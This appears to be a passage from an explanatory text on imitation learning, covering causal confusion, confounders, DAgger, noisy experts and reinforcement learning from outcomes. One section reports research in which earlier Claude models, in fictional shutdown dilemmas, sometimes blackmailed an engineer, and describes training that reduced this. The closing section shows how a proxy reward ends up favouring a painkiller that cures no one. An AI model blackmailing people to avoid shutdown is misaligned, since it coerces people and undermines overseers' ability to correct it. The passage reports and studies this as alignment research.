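For example, suppose the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.99. It could add a bonus of 990 for entering a certain situation and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At the assumed rate, these cancel exactly, since $990 - 0.99 \times 1000 = 0$, so the learner cannot tell from the data whether they belong in the reward. But if the true rate is 0.98, the visit is worth $990 - 0.98 \times 1000 = 10$, and if ordinary rewards are around 1, entering that situation looks like the person's main aim.

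Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in the observed behaviour can greatly change the inferred reward. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and someone is observed choosing the first of two actions 50.5 per cent of the time. The formula then implies that the first action is better by 0.02. If the true share is 49.5 per cent, the second action is better by 0.02. A learner with a few thousand records can easily mistake one share for the other.

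These worst cases may exaggerate the practical risk. Choosing the wrong action in the last example loses only 0.02 in reward, but Skalse and Abate's measure does not depend on the overall size of rewards, so the error counts as complete. A learner that prefers small rewards would also have no reason to add a bonus of 990 and a penalty of 1,000. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the set of possible rewards could avoid some of these failures, as long as the set still includes the true reward. They also recommend combining demonstrations with other kinds of data.

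There is also no guarantee if the learner is slightly wrong about what each action leads to. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that this problem, like the one with discount rates, should affect most models of demonstrators. Such errors are likely when the demonstrator acts for reasons the learner can't see. For example, a doctor who has seen a patient's kidney results may reduce the dose because she expects the full dose to do harm, while a learner without the results expects the full dose to help. If the learner assumes the doctor is rational, it can explain the reduced dose only by inferring that she values small doses for their own sake. It would then also give small doses to patients with healthy kidneys.

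## Telling an expert's reasons from coincidental habits

A learner that can't see a patient's kidney results may think a doctor simply prefers small doses when the doctor has a good reason for prescribing them. The opposite mistake tends to happen when the learner sees too much and bases its actions on something that only accompanied the expert's decisions. Demonstrations show which actions go with which situations, but the learner has to work out what in the situation made the expert act.

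### The brake light

The best-known example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes two driving models that learn from the same recordings. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked.

The first model learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the braking in the recordings very well, because a driver who has just started braking usually keeps braking for a while. But on the road the light comes on only after the model itself brakes, so the model doesn't brake for a pedestrian in front of the car. The second model has to base its braking on the pedestrian, and it drives well. Researchers call the first model's mistake causal confusion.

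Testing the model on more recordings from the same drivers doesn't reveal the problem, because the light and the braking are correlated in those recordings too. The correlation disappears only when the model drives.

To produce the effect on purpose, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to what the policy could see in several standard simulated tasks. In three Atari games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match those that didn't, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better than the one that didn't, but played worse.

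They found the same pattern in earlier results by Wang and colleagues, who had trained models to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Some of these models also received the car's own recent path.

| Measure | Without the path | With the path |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on unseen demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance driven | 269 | 145 |
| Interventions | 1.30 | 2.94 |
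| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

A developer who chose between these models by how well they predicted the demonstrations would have chosen the worse driver.

The remedy in the paper is to find out which inputs the expert really responds to. It has two steps:

1. Train one network while switching off a random subset of the inputs each time, and tell it which ones are off. With $n$ inputs, it learns a policy for each of the $2^n$ subsets.
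2. Find the right subset, either by letting different versions act and comparing their total rewards, or by asking the expert about situations where the versions disagree most.

Pong's 30 inputs have about a billion subsets. The method avoids trying them all by estimating separately how much each input helps. On two simple control tasks, it found the correct inputs, and a few tens of trial runs were enough to recover most of the lost performance.

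However, asking the expert didn't help with the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to the score. The method also works best if each input represents one thing. When they scrambled the inputs of one task so that each number mixed several quantities, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. A camera image isn't already divided into such inputs, so another network has to produce them first.

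### Repeating the last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that many reported cases of causal confusion have the same cause, which they call the copycat problem. In these cases, the policy infers the expert's previous action and repeats it.

Suppose a recording has 100 time steps, and the car waits at a red light for the first 60 and drives for the rest. A policy that always repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only once, when the light turns green, so it scores about 99 per cent. A policy that responds to the light but misclassifies it 3 per cent of the time scores 97 per cent. Yet the second policy mostly works on the road, while the first never moves off.

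This happens when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the previous action from its inputs. Two successive camera frames are enough to infer it, because they show whether the car is moving. Using a single frame avoids the problem but doesn't show how fast other cars are going, which a good driver needs to know.

Wen and colleagues tested for copying by training a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six simulated robot tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a humanoid robot, the prediction error was 0.018 for the clone and 0.693 for the expert. Some clones controlling a running robot never started to move. The clones that copied most tended to get the least reward.

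Removing all information about the previous action would do harm, because the right action usually is the same as the last one. Their method therefore removes only the part that the next action doesn't account for. A second network tries to guess the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the policy's internal summary $e_t$ of what it sees, and it also receives the correct next action $a_t$. Training pushes the summary to make this guess as hard as possible, which means maximising the entropy

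$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$$

This improved performance across the tasks, but the designer has to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue.

The problem persists in robotics. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies act on the current observation alone, and adding a history often makes them worse. The paper adds that a long history contains other irrelevant patterns besides past actions. Its method gives the policy only a few meaningful moments from the past. *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) instead trains the robot to answer questions about its video history as well as to act, which steers its memory towards what matters for the task.

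Hiding one misleading cue from a policy may lead it to rely on another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone policy copied the last velocity command. When the researchers withheld that command, the policy relied instead on the drone's measured velocity, which carries much the same information.

Where the expert looks also gives evidence of their reasons. A driver who brakes while looking at a cyclist is probably not reacting to the dashboard. *GABRIL* (2025) uses gaze recorded during the demonstrations to direct the policy's attention to the same parts of the image. The method isn't designed for the copycat problem, since gaze on one image doesn't show which past moments mattered.

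### Reasons the learner cannot see

In causal analysis, an unobserved confounder is something missing from the data that affects both the action and its result. Suppose a doctor sees each patient, while the learner sees only the chart, which gives age and weight. Frailty affects the dose the doctor chooses and also how well the patient does. With an arrow from each cause to its effect, the diagram is

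$$\begin{aligned} \text{chart} &\rightarrow \text{dose}, & \text{chart} &\rightarrow \text{outcome},\\ \text{frailty} &\rightarrow \text{dose}, & \text{frailty} &\rightarrow \text{outcome},\\ \text{dose} &\rightarrow \text{outcome} \end{aligned}$$

Suppose 30 per cent of patients with identical charts are frail. Frail patients do well only on a reduced dose, and the others only on a full one. A doctor who sees each patient in person always chooses the right dose. But the charts don't show who is frail, so to someone who has only the charts, she seems to reduce the dose at random for 30 per cent of these patients.

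A model that samples from what it has learned gives the right dose with probability $0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.58$. At a sampling temperature of zero, it gives everyone the full dose, which is right for 70 per cent of patients and wrong for every frail one. Training on more charts would not fix this. Methods that remove random error would also remove the doctor's skilled dose adjustments, treating them as inconsistency.

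Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, prove exactly when the diagram guarantees that a learner can match the expert. First, delete the arrows that leave the action. Then look for a set of variables $Z$ that the learner can see and that accounts for every remaining connection between the action $X$ and the outcome $Y$:

$$(Y \perp X \mid Z) \quad \text{once the arrows out of } X \text{ are gone}$$

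If such a set exists, the learner should copy how often the expert takes each action for each value of $Z$. Otherwise, the diagram alone can't guarantee success. The rule gives these answers for the doctor.

| Situation | Guaranteed to match the doctor? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frailty affects dose and outcome, and the chart omits it | No | Frailty still connects dose and outcome |
| Frailty affects the dose but makes no difference to the outcome | Yes | Reducing the dose for a random 30 per cent gives the same results |
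| The doctor judges frailty only from a nurse's score, which is in the chart | Yes | The score accounts for the connection |

The second row describes a habit that looks like a response to the patient but has no useful effect. The charts in the first two rows can be identical, so someone has to know whether frailty matters before drawing the diagram.

Their own example is drone footage of motorway traffic, which shows each car's position and speed but not the brake lights that drivers react to. In a simplified version where every quantity is either on or off, the driver is always right, but a policy that perfectly matches the filmed behaviour is right only half the time.

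Zhang and colleagues show that imitation is sometimes possible even when a problem fails the test, because the actual frequencies in the data can allow it when the diagram alone does not. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to sequences of actions.

Causal confusion fits the same scheme. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden cause of both the braking and the brake light. If the model doesn't detect the hazard, the light is the best available evidence that the driver saw one.

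### When a history reveals the reason

A learner can sometimes discover the missing information while acting. For example, a doctor may know from a blood test that a patient tolerates a drug badly. A learner without the test can find this out from the patient's response to the first few doses, provided those doses do no lasting harm.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study this case. They prove that a learner can eventually match the expert's average performance if the hidden fact stays the same throughout, the history reveals it, and early mistakes are recoverable. But the learner needs on-policy data, collected in situations it reached by its own actions, and behaviour cloning may fail even with unlimited recordings.

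The simplest example is a game with five levers, one of which is correct. The expert knows which one and nearly always pulls it. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the lever was correct, but the signal is sometimes wrong. The learner sees only the pulls and the signals.

Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 96 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time, and the signal is right 80 per cent of the time. The learner starts by choosing a lever at random, pulls lever 1, and gets a negative signal. The odds that lever 1 rather than lever 2 is correct should then fall by a factor of four, since $0.2/0.8 = 1/4$.

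A cloned policy has learned from histories in which the expert made every pull, so it treats its own pull of lever 1 as the expert's choice. This multiplies the odds in favour of lever 1 by $0.96/0.01 = 96$. Combined with the evidence from the lever's failure, the factor is $96 \times 1/4 = 24$. So the policy pulls lever 1 again, and the odds in its favour rise each time. In Swamy and colleagues' simulations, such learners could still be right only one time in five after 2,000 pulls.

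A less reliable expert can be safer to clone. If the expert pulled the correct lever 30 per cent of the time and each other lever 17.5 per cent of the time, the learner would treat its own pull as evidence that the lever was correct by a factor of only $0.3/0.175 \approx 1.7$. The negative signal would outweigh that evidence, and the learner would try another lever.

This is the copycat problem with a different explanation. The repeated action began as a random guess, and the policy then treated its own guess as evidence of what the expert knew. Swamy and colleagues argue that no method based only on recordings, including that of Wen and colleagues, is guaranteed to prevent this. A history also doesn't help if the hidden information changes at every step and leaves no trace, as a brake light on the car ahead might.

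### Asking what the expert would do here

The usual way to get on-policy data with expert advice is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe it as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
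3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

Without step 3, small errors can build up. If a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert visited, its extra cost over $T$ steps can be as high as $T^2\varepsilon$, because one error may lead to places where it has no idea what to do. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 200 steps, this worst case is 40 mistakes. DAgger's corresponding bound is roughly

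$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the total cost of a policy, $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, and $u$ is the most that a single mistake can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If $u = 2$, the extra cost in the same example is 0.4. (Foster and colleagues later showed that cloning with the log loss avoids the worst case if the candidate policies include the expert's own.)

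Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert. The track floated in space, so a kart could fall off. Ordinary cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, cloned policies often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from farther back, so its demonstrations didn't include that position.

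These questions also help with causal confusion. When the confused driving model fails to brake for a pedestrian, its brake light is off. If the expert says "brake", the dataset gains a case where the light is off and braking is right. After enough such cases, the light no longer predicts the expert's answers.

### Corrections for language-model agents

Language models that work through a long task, such as fixing a bug in a large program, have the same problem. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that the work of a student model trained to imitate a teacher drifted further from the teacher's over the course of a task.

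In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer describes a method in which the student starts the task and the expert takes over after a random number of turns and finishes it. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it. Lauffer explains that in DAgger the expert supplies only one action at a time, whereas a finished attempt can be checked with the program's own tests. The researchers keep only attempts that pass, and train the student only on the expert's part.

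The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The expert was another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Additional training data | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 full expert attempts | 36.0 |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert attempts | 39.0 |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert attempts | 40.0 |
| The same, also training on the student's part | 31.8 |
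| The same, without removing repetitive attempts | 36.4 |

With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 3-point advantage over a larger set of full attempts could be partly due to chance. The drop to 31.8 per cent is clearer. Every attempt in that dataset led to a correct fix, but imitating the student's part still removed nearly all the benefit. Passing the tests therefore didn't show that each step was worth copying. Some attempts had succeeded despite repeatedly rereading the same files.

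Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could provide the corrections instead. This would take a lot of the experts' time, because they would have to understand 20 or 30 turns of someone else's work before continuing it.

### A teacher who makes mistakes

DAgger's bound compares the learner with the expert, mistakes included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, ask whether a learner can do better and match the expert as they would be without random errors. They describe the expert's behaviour as

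$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu$$

where $\pi^*$ is the error-free policy, $\eta$ is the error rate, and $\nu$ describes which errors the expert makes.

If the learner has only recordings, the number it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the expert errs on 5 per cent of steps, only about 1 in 170 recordings of a 100-step task contains no error, since $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. In the worst case, an early error leads to situations that never arise in an error-free run, so very few recordings show what to do near the end of a task that has gone well. This holds even if the learner knows exactly how often and in what way the expert errs.

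If the learner can ask questions, it can reach those late situations itself. The expert's answers there are still wrong 5 per cent of the time, but errors from earlier steps no longer matter. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds then grows at most polynomially with the length of the task.

In one of their tests, small models were trained to add 31 numbers step by step, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The simulated expert had a 20 per cent chance of making an error at each step, and after its first error everything it wrote was random. Models trained with two versions of their method reached perfect accuracy. Those trained with cloning or two standard on-policy methods learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. The standard on-policy methods also let the student act, but they sampled its actions at random, while the new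 method always took the student's most probable action. This presumably kept the student on correct paths for longer, where the expert's advice was still useful.

The learner usually won't know the expert's errors in advance. Sriraman and colleagues show that it can still succeed if the error-free expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the errors are sufficiently scattered. Let $\rho$ be the largest share of errors that fall on any one action. The right action then has a probability of at least $1-\eta$, and each wrong one at most $\eta\rho$. The right action is certain to be the most common if $1-\eta > \eta\rho$, which is the paper's condition:

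$$\eta(1+\rho) < 1$$

An expert who errs 60 per cent of the time meets this condition if no single mistake accounts for more than half of the errors, since $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$. If all the errors are the same mistake, the left side is 1.2, and the learner would take that mistake for the expert's real policy. Asking the expert questions lets the learner reach the right situations, but it corrects the answers only as voting does.

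### What such questions can reveal

A consistently biased expert will therefore give biased corrections. If the expert in the kart game always takes bends too wide, they will steer the learner back towards the wide line wherever it ends up, and the learner will follow that line more reliably than before. Similarly, the tax expert who flatters everyone would flatter the users in any new conversation the chatbot got into.

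But the answers can reveal what an expert responds to, especially if someone chooses the questions for that purpose. To study the doctor who gives patients over seventy less of a drug, we could show her pairs of charts that differ in only one item and include the kidney results missing from the dataset.

| Change to the chart | Her answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Age from 68 to 72, with the same normal kidney results | The dose falls | She responds to age itself |
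| Kidney results from normal to poor, with the same age | The dose falls | She responds to the kidneys |

If the expert changes the dose only when the kidney results change, the learner needs those results, and a model that copies the link with age will underdose older patients with healthy kidneys. If she changes it only when the age changes, her habit may be a bias, a harmless matter of style, or a response to something else that tends to come with age. We can't tell which from her answers, because they show what she would do, not how the patients would fare.

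What the expert can see when she answers also matters. If she is looking at the patient and the learner isn't, her answer may rest on a reason hidden from the learner, just as the original demonstrations did. If she sees only the chart, the learner could have reached her answer from the same information, though it may be a worse decision. Comparing the two answers gives an idea of how much her skill depends on information that isn't in the chart.

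### How much experts can explain

Asking the doctor why she lowers the dose would be quicker, and annotators' explanations have already helped to separate slips from considered judgements. But experts often leave out much of what they do when they describe their own work, because much of their skill has become automatic and they no longer notice the steps.

Cognitive task analysis is a set of interview methods for recovering these steps. The interviewer goes through a task with the expert and asks at each point what they noticed, what else they could have done and how they decided. In 2014, Maura Sullivan and colleagues reported testing this with three surgeons who taught an emergency operation to open a patient's airway. They compared what the surgeons said while teaching with a full list of steps, compiled from interviews with several experts. On average, the surgeons left out 71 per cent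 of the clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. When interviewed later, they described 44 per cent of all the steps unprompted and 66 per cent after prompting.

These percentages are rough because they come from only three surgeons. They also measure the surgeons against what other surgeons said, so they leave out anything that none of them could put into words. The large gap for decisions is a particular problem for imitation learning, because a video shows the actions but not the decisions behind them.

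Even when an expert gives a reason, it may be wrong. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own behaviour and offer whatever explanation seems plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

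Shoppers choosing between identical stockings have no good reason for their choice, so we may learn little from the study about an engineer who follows a written procedure. But it is still best to treat an expert's account as a hypothesis to test. If the doctor says that she goes by kidney function, we can use the paired charts to check whether her doses fit that account.

### Training a model on reasons

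A stated reason can be useful in training even if it doesn't describe how anyone reached a decision. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on this point at the AI company Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's earlier Claude models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and found evidence that he was having an affair, and it sometimes blackmailed him.

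The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. For a second dataset, they generated new answers with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about rules and openness, and removed the instruction before training. The AI behaved well in both datasets, but in the second it was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice. In a third dataset, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical problem, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over three tests.

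| Training data | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22 |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the tests | 30 | 15 |
| Good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | 30 | About 3 |
| The same, with more data | 85 | About 1 |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 | About 1 |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest dataset of test-like dilemmas, but used about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also carried over better to a separate, broader set of automated checks, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on test-like dilemmas.

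The first two datasets come close to a controlled comparison, because the AI makes acceptable choices in both and they differ mainly in the explanation. Still, the instruction may have improved the answers in other ways. The advice dataset also relied on a late step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that using both seems to work best.

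Training on principles also helped when the text contained no demonstrations in the usual sense. In one experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and they described the characters' reasons as well as their actions.

Claude, not human experts, wrote the dilemmas and answers in these demonstrations, and the reasons came from a written document rather than from anyone's account of a past decision. The experiments therefore avoid the problem that Nisbett and Wilson described, but they don't show how well the method would work with the reasons a surgeon or tax adviser gives.

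For that purpose, an expert's reason would have to be sound, whether or not it motivated her at the time. A poor reason could do more harm than a poor demonstration, because reasons seem to carry over to new cases. If the doctor explained her low doses by saying that older people always need less medicine, a model might also lower the doses of drugs that she prescribes correctly.

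## Correcting imitation with measured outcomes

Records of patient outcomes could reveal the shared error in the earlier example, where doctors averaged 106 mg and the best dose was 100 mg. If patients do better on 100 mg than similar patients do on 106 mg, the higher dose is a bias, no matter how many doctors share it.

Reinforcement learning can use outcomes in this way to improve a policy that began as an imitator:

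1. Train a policy $\pi_0$ on demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, usually several times in each situation.
3. Measure how each attempt turned out and turn the result into a reward.
4. Make the actions in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable, then return to step 2.

The demonstrations give the policy sensible actions to try, and the outcomes decide between them.

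### The penalty for leaving the imitation policy

Training usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The best policy under this objective has the form given earlier for preference training. It multiplies each action's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results, so the weight $\beta$ determines how much of the demonstrators' behaviour the policy retains.

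Suppose 95 per cent of doctors prescribe a high dose, which cures 60 per cent of patients, and the other 5 per cent prescribe a lower dose, which cures 80 per cent. A vote among the doctors would choose the high dose. If the reward is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise, training changes the odds of the high dose from 19 to

$$19 \times e^{-0.2/\beta}$$

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Patients given the high dose (%) | Patients cured (%) |
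|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95 | 61 |
| 1 | 94 | 61 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 66 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 75 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 80 |

The high dose loses its majority once $\beta$ falls below $0.2/\ln 19 \approx 0.068$. If 99.9 per cent of doctors had prescribed it, $\beta$ would have to fall below 0.029.

A harmless stylistic habit stays in the policy no matter how much weight outcomes get. If both doses worked equally well, the exponential would equal 1 and the odds would stay at 19 to 1. Outcomes also can't correct a habit that the imitation policy always follows, because an action the policy never takes keeps its probability of zero.

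### AlphaGo Zero

Go offers an unusually direct comparison between copying people and learning from results. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Its network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and this search usually finds better moves than the network alone. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimate towards the actual result of the game.

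For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict moves in amateur games. They tested both kinds of network on professional games.

| Network | Professional moves predicted (%) | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3 | 0.207 |
| Self-play for 3 days | 49.0 | 0.177 |
| Self-play for 40 days, larger network | 51.3 | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was the best at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. (Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won the professional games, but the errors in their own table show the opposite.)

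The self-play networks predicted about half of the professionals' moves without training on human games, presumably because many of those moves are good. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later chose previously unknown variations over them.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A version trained for 40 days then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games, so human habits might have held it back. However, Master also used hand-designed inputs, which could explain part of the gap. Master had also surpassed human level despite starting from imitation, beating top professionals 60–0.

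AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, a definite winner for every game and 4.9 million practice games in its first three days. Few other tasks offer these conditions, and doctors, for example, can't practise on millions of patients.

### What demonstrations added to DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar comparison between two language models with the same pretrained base. R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning on demonstrations. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded those with the right result and the required format. Training then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

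$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct, each correct answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more probable.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the reward did not penalize either problem.

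For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand demonstrations of readable reasoning. These mainly taught presentation, because they came largely from R1-Zero's own solutions. The team kept the correct ones, had people rewrite some in a more natural style, used those as examples for a model that rewrote the rest, and had people check the results.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the starting demonstrations | R1 after reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
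|---|---|---|---|---|
| American mathematics competition | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics competition | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Following format instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests, judged by GPT-4 | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

The starting demonstrations made the model much better at following instructions but worse at mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset. Reinforcement learning then recovered much of the lost mathematical performance. The final R1 was also trained on about 800,000 further examples and with rewards for helpfulness, so the starting demonstrations don't explain all of its advantage in the last two rows. R1-Zero remained ahead of the final R1 on the Chinese competition and the science questions.

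DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance. Readable reasoning is part of the task, not just a matter of style, when a person has to follow the argument, but a program that checks only the final answer doesn't measure it, so DeepSeek had to encourage it separately.

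The penalty did little to preserve the starting model's habits, because DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy $\pi_0$ with the latest version every 400 steps. With $\beta$ that low, the theory predicts that the trained policy in the earlier example would almost never choose the high dose, even if the lower dose cured only an extra 1 per cent of patients.

R1-Zero also relied more on people than AlphaGo Zero did. Its base model had already learned from a huge amount of human text, including mathematics and code, and from web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models.

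### Learning to recover from mistakes

Robots can't practise as cheaply as programs that play Go, and they often have no automatic measure of success. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, present a method that lets a robot learn from its own attempts without such a measure and without further help from an expert:

1. Clone the demonstrations, let the resulting policy act, and record its attempts.
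2. Train a world model to predict what each action leads to, and a reward model to tell the expert's situations from the robot's.
3. When the robot acts, take the cloned policy's plan for the next eight steps and try out hundreds of small changes to it in the world model. Carry out the first step of the best plan, then plan again.
4. From time to time, train the cloned policy to imitate the improved plans.

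The reward model $R$ learns by making this difference as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[R]$$

It therefore gives high scores to situations that resemble the expert's. If the robot nearly drops an object, the search looks for movements that lead back to such situations.

On 12 simulated tasks, SAILOR consistently outperformed behaviour cloning trained on the same demonstrations. In a further comparison, Jain and colleagues gave cloning 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations, and it still did worse. Cloning stopped improving after about 100 demonstrations. A likely reason is that the experts' recordings seldom show how to recover from a mistake, as in the kart-racing game.

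However, SAILOR's reward, like LEOS-IL's score, comes from the demonstrations rather than from measured outcomes. If every operator grips a tool badly, the bad grip counts as expert behaviour, and the search will steer the robot back to it. Removing that bias would require a reward for completing the task.

### Judges' decisions and defendants' behaviour

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. A model trained to predict judges' decisions copies any bias the judges share. Training it to predict defendants' behaviour instead can expose that bias.

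In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) modelled both defendants' behaviour and judges' decisions. In a simulation based on the model of behaviour, crime (which here includes failing to return to court) fell by up to a quarter with no more people in jail, or the number of people in jail fell by about 42 per cent with no more crime. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded from the model of judges' decisions that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. This helped to explain why there was so much room for improvement, and it fits the older finding that models of judges often outperform the judges themselves.

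But the outcome data are incomplete, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. The judge's decisions determine which outcomes we can observe, and the released defendants are not a random sample. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives this difficulty its name.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. A judge releases 60, of whom 12 fail to return to court, and jails 40. A model trained on the released defendants predicts a failure rate of 20 per cent for everyone. If the judge chose whom to jail by how they behaved in the courtroom, the other 40 might have been much riskier. The true rate for the whole group could be anything from 12 to 52 per cent.

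The doctor who reduces the dose only for frail patients creates a similar problem. All her patients do well on the dose she chooses, so a learner trained only on her charts would infer that the choice doesn't matter. To find out that it does, someone would have to give patients doses she would not have chosen, which may be unethical.

Differences between judges offer a partial solution. Suppose cases reach judges more or less at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 while a strict one releases 80. The model can then choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. We know how all of the remaining 80 behaved, so we can compare them fairly with the strict judge's 80. This tests whether the model is better than the strict judge at choosing whom to jail, but it doesn't show how well the model would judge defendants whom even lenient judges always jail.

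In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose using agreement among experts to fill in missing outcomes. If nearly every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, the model can treat that kind as high-risk. The model then imitates the judges in the cases where outcomes are missing, so it also picks up any bias they share in those cases.

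### Slow outcomes and poor proxies

Outcomes can take too long to measure, even when nobody's decisions prevent them from being observed. DeepSeek made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and its R1 model improved less there than in mathematics. The team also left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness was hard to determine.

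A quicker measure may reward the wrong thing. Suppose the clinic in the dosing example can't wait to see who is cured, so it asks patients after a week whether they feel better. Everyone who is on the way to a cure says yes. But one doctor in a thousand prescribes a painkiller that makes every patient feel better but doesn't cure any of them. The table shows the best policy when the patients' answers are the reward and the objective is otherwise the same as before.

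| Penalty weight $\beta$ | High dose (%) | Lower dose (%) | Painkiller (%) | Patients really cured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 94.9 | 5 | 0.1 | 61 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 27 | 4 | 63 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 41 | 45 | 41 |
| 0.02 | Under 1 | Under 1 | Over 99 | Under 1 |

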